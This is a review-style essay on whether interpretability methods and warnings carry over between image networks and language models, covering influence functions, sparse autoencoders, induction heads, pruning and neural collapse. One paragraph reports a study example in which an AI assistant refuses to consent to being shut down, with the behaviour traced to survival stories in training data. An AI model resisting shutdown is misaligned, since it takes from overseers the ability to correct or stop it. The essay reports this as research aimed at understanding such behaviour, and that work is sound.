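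The ImageNet result is a slightly unfair test of influence functions. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, so removing one should hardly matter. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily exceed the effect of removing a single training image. Their retrained networks were therefore a poor standard for judging the estimates. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined such experiments because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

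Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different explanation. They argued that influence functions in neural networks estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Roughly, they estimate what would happen if the network learned a bit more from one example while staying close to its current weights and its current outputs:

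minimise: (average change in outputs) + εL(z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ is the weights at the end of training and λ sets the penalty for moving away from them. This question has a definite answer even when training stopped early. It is also a more local question than the original one, and a good answer to it may say little about what would have happened if the example had never been in the training data.

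*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) used influence functions to trace the predictions of text models to their training examples. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model it had been applied to before was a vision transformer with 300 million. To make the computation feasible, Grosse, Bae and colleagues treated the layers as independent and replaced each layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices, which are easy to invert.

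In one example from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages only shared short strings of words with the answer. One was a news article about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Safety researchers would like this sort of evidence because it suggests that the model was imitating stories about survival. Grosse and colleagues generally interpret their role-playing results as imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

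One strange limitation was that a training passage had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero.

But Grosse and colleagues checked how well their estimates matched local changes to the trained model, not the results of retraining it. They warn that the method probably misses important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also searched only part of the training data, used only the MLP layers, and analysed pretrained models, although the shutdown conversation came from a fine-tuned one.

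### Later tests of influence on text

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions mostly do not work on large language models (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, then checked whether influence functions could trace a harmful answer back to the harmful examples. For Llama 2, a standard version of the method was right 95% of the time when harmful examples made up half of the data, but only 0.3% of the time when they made up 8%. Simply looking for training examples with similar activations worked about 98% of the time in both cases.

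In that comparison, Li and colleagues assumed that the examples responsible for a harmful answer were the harmful ones. This is plausible, but they never confirmed it by retraining the model without individual examples. A test that scores methods on finding similar examples will also tend to favour a method that looks for similarity.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a better test in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without any sentences they could find that used a certain grammatical construction, such as "himself" referring back to "the boy". They kept the test sentences that only the first model got right, because those successes should depend on the removed sentences. They then ranked the training sentences by how much each one favoured a correct test sentence over a nearly identical wrong one.

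For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences had the right construction. For "himself" and similar words, the share was only 30% in the largest model, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. On facts, such as the capital of Poland, the best score was 35% for models trained on one collection of text and 26% for models trained on another.

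Not all the misses were mistakes, because many of the sentences that lacked the construction were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". On average, the method does find relevant text. Facts are harder, partly because a model can learn them from many places. Removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points.

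*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) comes close to directly comparing vision and language. It reports that Infusion, which uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples, reliably changed behaviour only in vision settings, and that the effects shrank further when transformers and language models trained for longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

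Influence functions carried over to language models, and they are good enough to suggest which training data a behaviour came from. I wouldn't use them to prove it, or to decide who should be paid for training data. New uses are still appearing. *Steering by Influence* (2026) combines them with steering vectors. The aim is to favour directions specific to a concept over ones that disturb the whole model.

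### Feature visualization

Feature visualization makes a neuron fire harder by changing a picture a little at a time. If a is the neuron's activation and x the picture, each step is roughly

x ← x + η(∂a/∂x)

where η is a small number. This works because pixels are continuous. A slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel, so many tiny improvements can add up to a picture of curves.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so researchers can't change a token gradually into another. They could calculate the gradient for a token's vector and move the vector slightly, but it would no longer match any token. Replacing it with the nearest real token could undo the improvement. Trying every sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

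Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, list this contrast between discrete and continuous input as a basic difference between language and vision interpretability. They also note that vision researchers relied on feature visualization and studying attention, while language researchers turned to circuits and sparse autoencoders.

Replacing feature visualization in language models matters because the method supplied part of the causal evidence for curve detectors in vision models. The obvious replacement is to collect the texts that make a neuron fire most strongly. But the researcher then sees only what is in the collection, and several properties may occur together in those texts, which makes it hard to tell which one the neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues partly avoided these problems by having a model write new text from a description of a neuron. Because this method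 needs a description to start from, it will tend to confirm a property that somebody already suspected, whereas feature visualization starts from noise.

Losing feature visualization may matter less than it seemed to in 2020, given Casper's and Cammarata's doubts about visualizations of deeper neurons. The technique should still be usable on the image side of a multimodal model, where the inputs are continuous pixels. The original method didn't carry over to text because tokens are discrete, an obstacle that was predictable from the inputs.

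### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), by Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, tests one new method on both small toy networks and language models, which is rare. It also reports a disappointing result for that method, and teams publish such results about their own methods even more rarely.

The idea was to find better directions than neurons for describing each layer. The method first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and discards those that hardly vary at all. Then, working backwards from the output, it calculates how each direction in one layer affects the features of the next:

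J_ij = ∂(feature i in the next layer) / ∂(direction j in this layer)

The method rotates the layer to align with the directions that most strongly affect later layers, and drops directions that have no effect. PCA alone would keep a direction that varies a lot even if it had no effect on later layers. The researchers hoped that the new directions would interact sparsely, with each one affecting only a few directions in the next layer.

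Bushnaq and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. In every layer of all five, the new directions needed fewer connections than PCA directions did to preserve the network's accuracy. The method also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. When they set the value along this direction to its average for the true answer, the network's accuracy on all ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood what the direction did.

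The paper's abstract also reports gains on modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. The detailed results are more mixed. The new directions needed fewer connections than PCA's across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP layer in only three. The new method also left out more of the directions that later layers didn't use, but its features were not consistently purer than PCA's.

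On GPT-2 Small, the method's directions were no more interpretable than PCA's. The first four directions in a middle layer tracked a token's position in the text, and a random selection of the others made little sense. For example, feature 109 activated most strongly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained the texts that activated it moderately. The method's directions needed slightly fewer connections than PCA's in some layers of GPT-2 Small, and consistently fewer in the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M, an even smaller language model. The team thought that a gain similar to the one on TinyStories-1M would still be too small to be useful on GPT-2 Small.

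Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method failed on language models because it wrongly assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Layers with more features than dimensions would fit with superposition in the residual stream, but the method's failure is fairly weak evidence for any particular explanation.

This comparison doesn't show that a vision method failed on language, because the easy cases were easy in several ways. The modular addition model was itself a transformer. The CIFAR-10 networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and no convolutions, and they classified only 47–48% of images correctly, compared with 41% for a simple classifier working directly from the pixels. A better comparison would run the method on InceptionV1 and on a language model of similar size.

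### Sparse autoencoders, from language to vision

Sparse autoencoders were used on images before they became popular through work on language models and then returned to vision. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites their use on images in 2013 and on word vectors in 2018, and applies the newer language model version to the patches of vision transformers.

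Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 sparse autoencoders for vision transformers, mainly CLIP and DINO. Each autoencoder has 49,152 features for a layer with 768 dimensions. The method worked, but it needed different settings than it does for language models. Good autoencoders for GPT-2 Small use about 12 to 74 active features per token, while those for CLIP needed more than 500 per image patch to reach comparable reconstruction quality. When the team limited the number of active features to 64 or 128, some features still mixed several meanings.

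CLIP may use more features per patch than language models use per token partly because each patch has to represent more of the input. This version of CLIP cuts a picture into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch represents about 20 times as large a share of the input. Dividing CLIP's 500 features by 20 gives 25, which is within the range for language. Pictures may also be denser than text, or the training recipes borrowed from language may not suit images well. Joseph and colleagues leave the question open. In some layers, replacing CLIP's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy even reduced the model's error, possibly because the copy left out noise.

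Labelling is another obstacle. Text features come with the words that activate them, whereas a feature that fires for pictures of dogs might represent dogs, one breed, or something the dogs are doing. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML conference, avoid the problem by reusing features that already have labels. Their method, VISTA, applies to a model in which a vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, a linear layer called a projector converts these vectors, and a language model reads the result. The encoder and the language model stay fixed. Only the projector learns, and VISTA adds a second term to its training objective:

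loss = (error in the text output) + average over layers of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

where e is the language model's vector for an image patch, and SAE(e) is its reconstruction by an autoencoder trained only on text. The second term pushes the projector to describe pictures in terms the text autoencoder can already represent.

Kravets and colleagues took the three most active text features at each layer and had another model judge whether at least one of their labels matched something in the picture. VISTA roughly tripled the share of matches. The share was about as high for 500 images unlike the training photographs.

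How accurately the features located objects in the picture depended heavily on the encoder. With DINOv2, the patch that most activated a feature such as "cat" was on the cat 93% of the time, compared with 20% for CLIP. CLIP is trained to match whole pictures with captions, which probably does little to make it encode where things are.

The team then edited the model's representation of an object by adding or subtracting text features at the image patches that showed it. On a scale from 0 to 2, replacing an object scored 1.46 with VISTA, compared with 0.99 for the best method based on vision autoencoders. Without the extra training term, the same edits scored 0.06. Removing an object was less precise; when the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there instead.

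VISTA is useful engineering, but its title could mislead. The image vectors match the text features because an extra training term made them match. In a version of Llama trained without that term, the image vectors did not come to resemble text in this way at any layer. The result therefore doesn't suggest that an independently trained vision network has the same features as a language model, and InceptionV1's features would need a similar translation before a text autoencoder could work on them.

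### Tests with randomised networks

Warnings about methods also carried over from vision to language. They started with saliency maps, which colour a picture to show how much each pixel affects a classifier's answer, usually by calculating the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A map that highlights a bird's beak looks like a convincing explanation of why the network answered "bird".

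In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights they had randomised. A randomised network has learned nothing, so its maps should look different, but Kim and colleagues report that the two could look similar. Some of these maps must therefore mostly reflect features of the picture, such as its edges, rather than anything the network had learned. People had found the maps convincing because the highlighted parts made sense to them.

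An experiment by Alain and Bengio had given a hint of this two years earlier. They put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% after the random layers. Someone who saw only the 2% might have wrongly concluded that the network had learned to recognise digits.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of those models. An AI model then wrote a description of each feature and tried to use it to pick out the tokens that activate the feature. This is a standard way to score whether features are interpretable.

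In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and the autoencoders reconstructed their activations about equally well. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. The random models probably scored well because a random network still responds similarly to each occurrence of a word such as "Tuesday". An autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature there, and a description of that feature will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

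The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature spread its activation over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires for one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally for eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed lower. Sparse autoencoders therefore do seem to find something in trained models that isn't in random ones, but the usual scores hardly show it.

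The warning doesn't apply everywhere. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores did separate trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and in their own results the gap was wider for the smallest models. Autoencoders also did much better on trained chess-playing transformers than on random ones. It makes sense to run the random version every time, because the extra work is small compared with the harm of a wrong conclusion. It would also be a good control for the extra curve detectors that an autoencoder found in InceptionV1.

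This test carried over more easily than most of the methods because people can mistake the structure of the input for something the network learned, whether the input is an image or text. The finding that influence functions are fragile carried over in much the same way. Basu's experiments on images gave researchers good reason to distrust influence estimates for language models three years before anyone computed them for a model with 52 billion parameters.

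A warning can still be costly if it's mistaken, as the one against studying single neurons may have been.

### Outcomes

The table doesn't show how often methods carry over, because it includes only cases that are well known or unusually well documented. Researchers may never have published some failed attempts to apply a method to language models.

| Method or warning | Image networks | Language models | Did it carry over? |
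|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes and concept vectors | Found class information layer by layer and linked stripes to zebras | Probes are widely used, and steering changes behaviour | Yes, although language researchers had similar ideas earlier |
| Influence functions | Accurate in very small networks, often poor in deep ones | Find related text on average, but do badly on facts | Partly |
| Feature visualization | Gave causal evidence about neurons | Discrete tokens rule out the original procedure | No, but there are partial substitutes |
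| Local Interaction Basis | Clear gain on tiny CIFAR-10 networks | Mixed on modular addition, no gain in interpretability on GPT-2 Small | No, though the test doesn't isolate vision from language |
| Sparse autoencoders (language to vision) | Work on vision transformers, with many more active features | Extract many interpretable features | Yes, with different settings |
| VISTA (language to vision) | Text labels describe image patches after extra training | Supply the labelled features | Yes, because training forces the match |
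| Warning: compare with a random network | Some saliency maps looked much the same | Common autoencoder scores looked much the same | Yes |
| Warning: influence estimates are fragile | Accuracy fell in deeper networks | Several later tests found weak or uneven results | Yes |

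## Does a finding in a small network hold in a large one?

InceptionV1 and a frontier language model differ in size, data, architecture and training, so when a finding from InceptionV1 fails in the language model, comparing the two can't show which difference is responsible. The switch from images to text may not be the reason. Influence estimates, for example, lost accuracy when researchers moved from tiny image classifiers to ResNet-50, which is also an image classifier. Studies that change fewer factors at a time suggest that people often blame size for effects of training.

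### Are larger vision models easier to interpret?

If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, a larger network should be able to give more features their own neuron. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

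They drew 84 neurons at random from each model. For each neuron, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% on every model. None of the newer models beat InceptionV1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs. The task was easy because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the neuron's range. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, scores fell sharply, and with feature visualizations they fell almost to chance.

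*Capability ≠ Interpretability* later showed that people can sometimes choose correctly in this test without understanding the neuron, by ruling out the wrong photograph. It replaced the nine strongly activating images with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information, and participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, so the transformer scored further above its baseline. Small differences between the nine models therefore mean little, though a large benefit from size would probably still have shown up.

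The newer test compares sizes more cleanly, using two vision transformers that both learned from labels. People scored higher at pointing to where a feature fired in the larger one (86 against 80.3), but their descriptions of features were no more plausible. Four models of the larger size with other kinds of training scored between 71 and 79.7, so training made at least as much difference as size.

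Automated measures give somewhat different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower on interpretability. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a measure that agrees well with human results and would make much larger comparisons practical. The human study covered only a thirteenfold range of sizes, and its largest model was smaller than GPT-2 Small, so it is very weak evidence about networks the size of a frontier model.

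### Induction heads in larger language models

Induction heads are the best-known circuit that researchers found in tiny language models and then in larger ones. To complete a repeated name such as Dursley, an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. If the model splits the name into "Durs" and "ley", the position of "ley" records that "Durs" came before. When "Durs" appears again, the induction head finds that record and attends to "ley". A model with one attention layer can't do this, because the induction head needs the earlier head's output.

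Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as

score = (loss at token 50) − (loss at token 500)

which is positive if the model predicts better once it has read more of the text. In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, over the same few billion tokens in which induction heads formed. A score of 0.4 means that the probability given to the correct token is typically about 1.5 times higher at token 500 than at token 50. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models made the jump too.

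Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all in-context learning, but they had no such experiments on their full-scale models. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for the smallest models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. They argued that every measurement looked similar across model sizes, but warned that extrapolating over many orders of magnitude calls for caution. They also saw signs of a second mechanism for induction heads in GPT-2, which uses token positions.

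In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed attention heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as capitalising a word. Some heads act as both kinds to some degree, so the researchers removed the top heads of one kind but kept any that were also in the top 2% of the other.

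The researchers then gave each model ten worked examples and a new question. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads hurt it badly, and the gap between the two kinds widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind hurt accuracy about equally.

By Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still mattered more in most of the larger models, though the gap narrowed as size increased. The two papers are therefore compatible. Induction heads exist at every size tested, but they explain less about how a model learns from examples as the model gets larger. Size is a good explanation for this change because all the models process text, and the seven Pythia models were trained on the same data.

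Other experiments on small models agree only in part:

- *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight models it tested. Removing the MLP layer beside the top head did as much damage as removing the head, or more.
- In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on an artificial task. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance.
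- Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repeated strings to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. This made induction heads more active, but the models did not consistently learn better from examples.

A trend with model size in one family may not hold in a family built differently. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the pattern that Yin and Steinhardt found. It also reports that models that gained layers during training, or that run some layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than ordinary models do.

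### Lottery tickets

Researchers had to change the lottery ticket hypothesis before applying it to language. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller one, the "winning ticket", which could have trained alone to the same accuracy. To find it, researchers train the whole network, delete the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values, and repeat.

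Lottery tickets, which are pruned networks retrained from their initial weights, matched the accuracy of the full network for small image classifiers but not for larger ones. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that tickets from ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full networks. "Rewinding" fixed this by resetting the weights to their values from slightly after the start of training. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), rewinding to about 4% of the way through training gave full accuracy with 70% of the weights removed from either network.

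Frankle and colleagues explained the difference with a test of stability. They made two copies of a network, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and then mixed the final weights W₁ and W₂ in varying proportions α. If E is a network's error, the barrier between the copies is

max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]/2

A barrier near zero means the random order of the training data hardly affected where training ended up. Tickets reached full accuracy only when they were stable in this sense. Among the full networks, only the smallest was stable from the start. ResNet-50 became stable 20% of the way through training.

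This seems to depend more on how a network is trained than on its size. The smallest network, LeNet, has 266,000 parameters and classifies handwritten digits. ResNet-20 is almost the same size, with 274,000 parameters, and classifies small colour photographs. Yet tickets reset to the starting weights lost 0.1 points of accuracy in LeNet and 3.2 in ResNet-20. When Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with a tenth of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, its tickets lost no accuracy relative to the full network, although the full network's own accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.8%. In VGG-16, which has 14.7 million parameters, gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training was enough to prevent the loss.

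The training recipe and the difficulty of the task are therefore a better explanation than the number of parameters. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) supported this in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* by using a more stable training method, which let them reset even large networks all the way to their starting weights. They also concluded that tickets retrain to the same region that the full network had reached. If so, the ticket depends on training the full network first, and we can learn less from the lottery ticket hypothesis about random starting weights than it seemed.

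*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that later researchers found tickets in transformers by rewinding. Repeating the procedure on a frontier model would be extremely expensive, because removing 70% of the weights takes six rounds if each round removes 20% of those remaining, and every round needs its own training run. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) considers the lottery ticket hypothesis impractical for this reason, but credits it with influencing later work on efficient networks.

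### Pruning and very large activations

One way to shrink a trained network is to delete its smallest weights. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports that smaller vision models can usually lose at least half of their weights this way with very little loss of accuracy. But OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, collapsed when only 40% of its weights were deleted. Its perplexity rose above 100, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between 100 equally likely tokens.

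Part of this contrast comes from how performance was measured. A classifier only has to rank the right label first, while perplexity depends on the exact probability the model gives every token, and *SparseGPT* notes how sensitive that measure is. But the pruned language models also fell to nearly random performance on other tests, so perplexity's sensitivity doesn't fully explain the failure. The problem was the rule for choosing which weights to remove, because *SparseGPT*'s own method removed half of them and kept accuracy close to the original. The claim that trained networks contain many removable weights therefore held in language models, although the simplest way of finding those weights didn't work.

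A likely reason is that large language models have a few activations far larger than the rest. A weight's contribution to the next layer is the weight multiplied by its input, so a weight of 0.01 on an input of 100 matters as much as a weight of 1 on an input of 1. Deleting the smaller weights is harmless only if the inputs are of similar size.

In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Dettmers and colleagues looked for unusually large activations in models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They searched for coordinates of the model's internal vectors that reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of the token positions. According to the summary of their findings in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), a few coordinates become about 100 times larger than typical ones at around 6 billion parameters, and setting them to zero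 badly damages the model's predictions.

The threshold of 6 billion parameters probably resulted from how developers trained models at the time, although it had seemed to be a clear case of something that appears only at scale. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, which works badly when a few numbers are enormous. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) used a training recipe designed to suppress these outliers, and could then quantize models with 410 million to 52 billion parameters with very little loss in performance. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) reports that newer models such as Mistral 7B handle quantization much better than the older OPT 6.7B, which is about the same size.

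Text isn't necessary either. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared three vision transformers of the same size. Two of them, trained as CLIP and DINOv2, had a handful of huge activations. The third, trained as an MAE to fill in missing parts of pictures, had one coordinate that was large for every token instead. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes huge activations in transformers that generate images, across several model sizes. (A few huge individual activations are not quite the same thing as a coordinate that is large across many tokens, so evidence about one doesn't settle the cause of the other.)

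Size may still make outliers more likely under a given training recipe, but these results suggest that the recipe and the transformer architecture matter more than the switch to language does. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found ways to eliminate most outliers with little effect on accuracy, so the damage from zeroing them doesn't show that a model has to have them.

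### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that image classifiers develop late in training, after they stop making mistakes on their training data. In the last layer, the vectors for all pictures of one class converge towards a single point, the class mean. The class means also spread out evenly around their common centre. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from that centre, is −1/(C − 1).

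Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for this in 230 language models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They treated each possible next token as a class. Language modelling breaks all four of the usual conditions for collapse:

- The classes should be few enough to spread out evenly, but there were 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions.
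- They should be equally common, and tokens are not.
- Each input should have one right label. Over half of the stories began with "Once upon a time", but a comma followed only about three quarters of the time.
- Training should continue well beyond the point of zero error, which language models never reach.

The language models showed only partial neural collapse. In larger models, the vectors for each token were less scattered, by the researchers' measure, and the tokens' mean vectors were spread out more evenly. But a perfectly even arrangement is impossible with so many tokens, and the mean vectors did not line up with the model's output weights as they do in classifiers.

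The trend towards less scatter may be partly an artefact. The standard measure for two classes a and b is

(σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖²)

where σ² is the spread within a class and μ is its mean. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart. With that change, doubling the length of every vector cuts the score to a quarter, although the arrangement is exactly the same. They also found that the class means grew longer in wider models.

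*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the modified measure produced a false trend with size in an earlier version of the paper. Abrahao then examined 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using shares of the total variance, which don't depend on the vectors' length. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was among contexts that led to the same next token. There was no consistent trend with size. He studied different models and a slightly earlier layer, so this doesn't refute Wu and Papyan, but it casts doubt on the idea that larger language models are gradually approaching collapse.

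Abrahao argues that the variance stores information about the context. Suppose a group contains only two tokens, and the model gives one of them an average probability of q within the group. If I is the information that the context supplies about which token comes next, and R limits how far apart the two tokens' output weights can be, he proves that the spread D of the vectors satisfies

D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²

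If the choice depends on context, D can't be zero. A closely related inequality held for all 286 token pairs he tested. The typical value was 21 times the minimum, so the theory explains why some spread has to remain but not why there is so much.

Training on a different task is the best explanation here. Text matters mainly because predicting it involves many possible answers, few of them certain. This is another reason to doubt that Cammarata's result for the last layer of image classifiers would hold in language models.

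### Comparisons that would separate the causes

With only InceptionV1 and a frontier language model, researchers have half of a two-by-two comparison. They also need a large image model and a small text model, ideally with the same architecture. If M is some measurement, such as the share of variance within classes, they can then calculate

(M for large text − M for small text) − (M for large image − M for small image)

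A result near zero means size has about the same effect on both kinds of data. A large result means a trend found in vision models is a poor guide to language models. Even this design leaves out the training recipe and objective, which explained much of the change in the cases above.

| Possible cause | Keep the same | Change | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Architecture, data and recipe | Number of parameters | Pythia models in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments |
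| Modality | Architecture, size and objective | Images or text | GPT-2 trained on each by Luo and Shen |
| Recipe | Architecture, size and data | Learning rate and similar settings | ResNet-20 in the lottery ticket experiments |
| Objective | Architecture, size and modality | Labels, captions or filling in gaps | The CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE vision transformers |

Neural collapse would be a good first test, because the competing explanations lead to different predictions. Researchers could train one transformer to sort documents into a few unambiguous topics, and another to predict the next piece of an image. Only the text classifier should collapse if the task causes the difference, and only the image predictor should collapse if text itself does.

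To test whether size explains large activations, researchers could train two series of models of increasing size, one with an older training recipe and one with a newer one. If large activations appeared at the same size in both series, size would be a better explanation than the recipe. For induction heads, researchers would need to repeat the removal experiments on larger models, with several training runs at each size, because Olsson and colleagues had only one run per model.

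Comparing models of different sizes has limits. Some of the behaviour that safety researchers care about barely exists in small models, so there is little to measure in them. Even a property that every model shares can change in amount. In the study of 23 open models, larger models needed more neurons per token. The experiments on induction heads, pruning and neural collapse also mostly used pretrained models, while a frontier assistant has gone through extensive post-training. Researchers could isolate the effect of post-training fairly easily by repeating each measurement on an open model before and after that training, which leaves the size and architecture unchanged.
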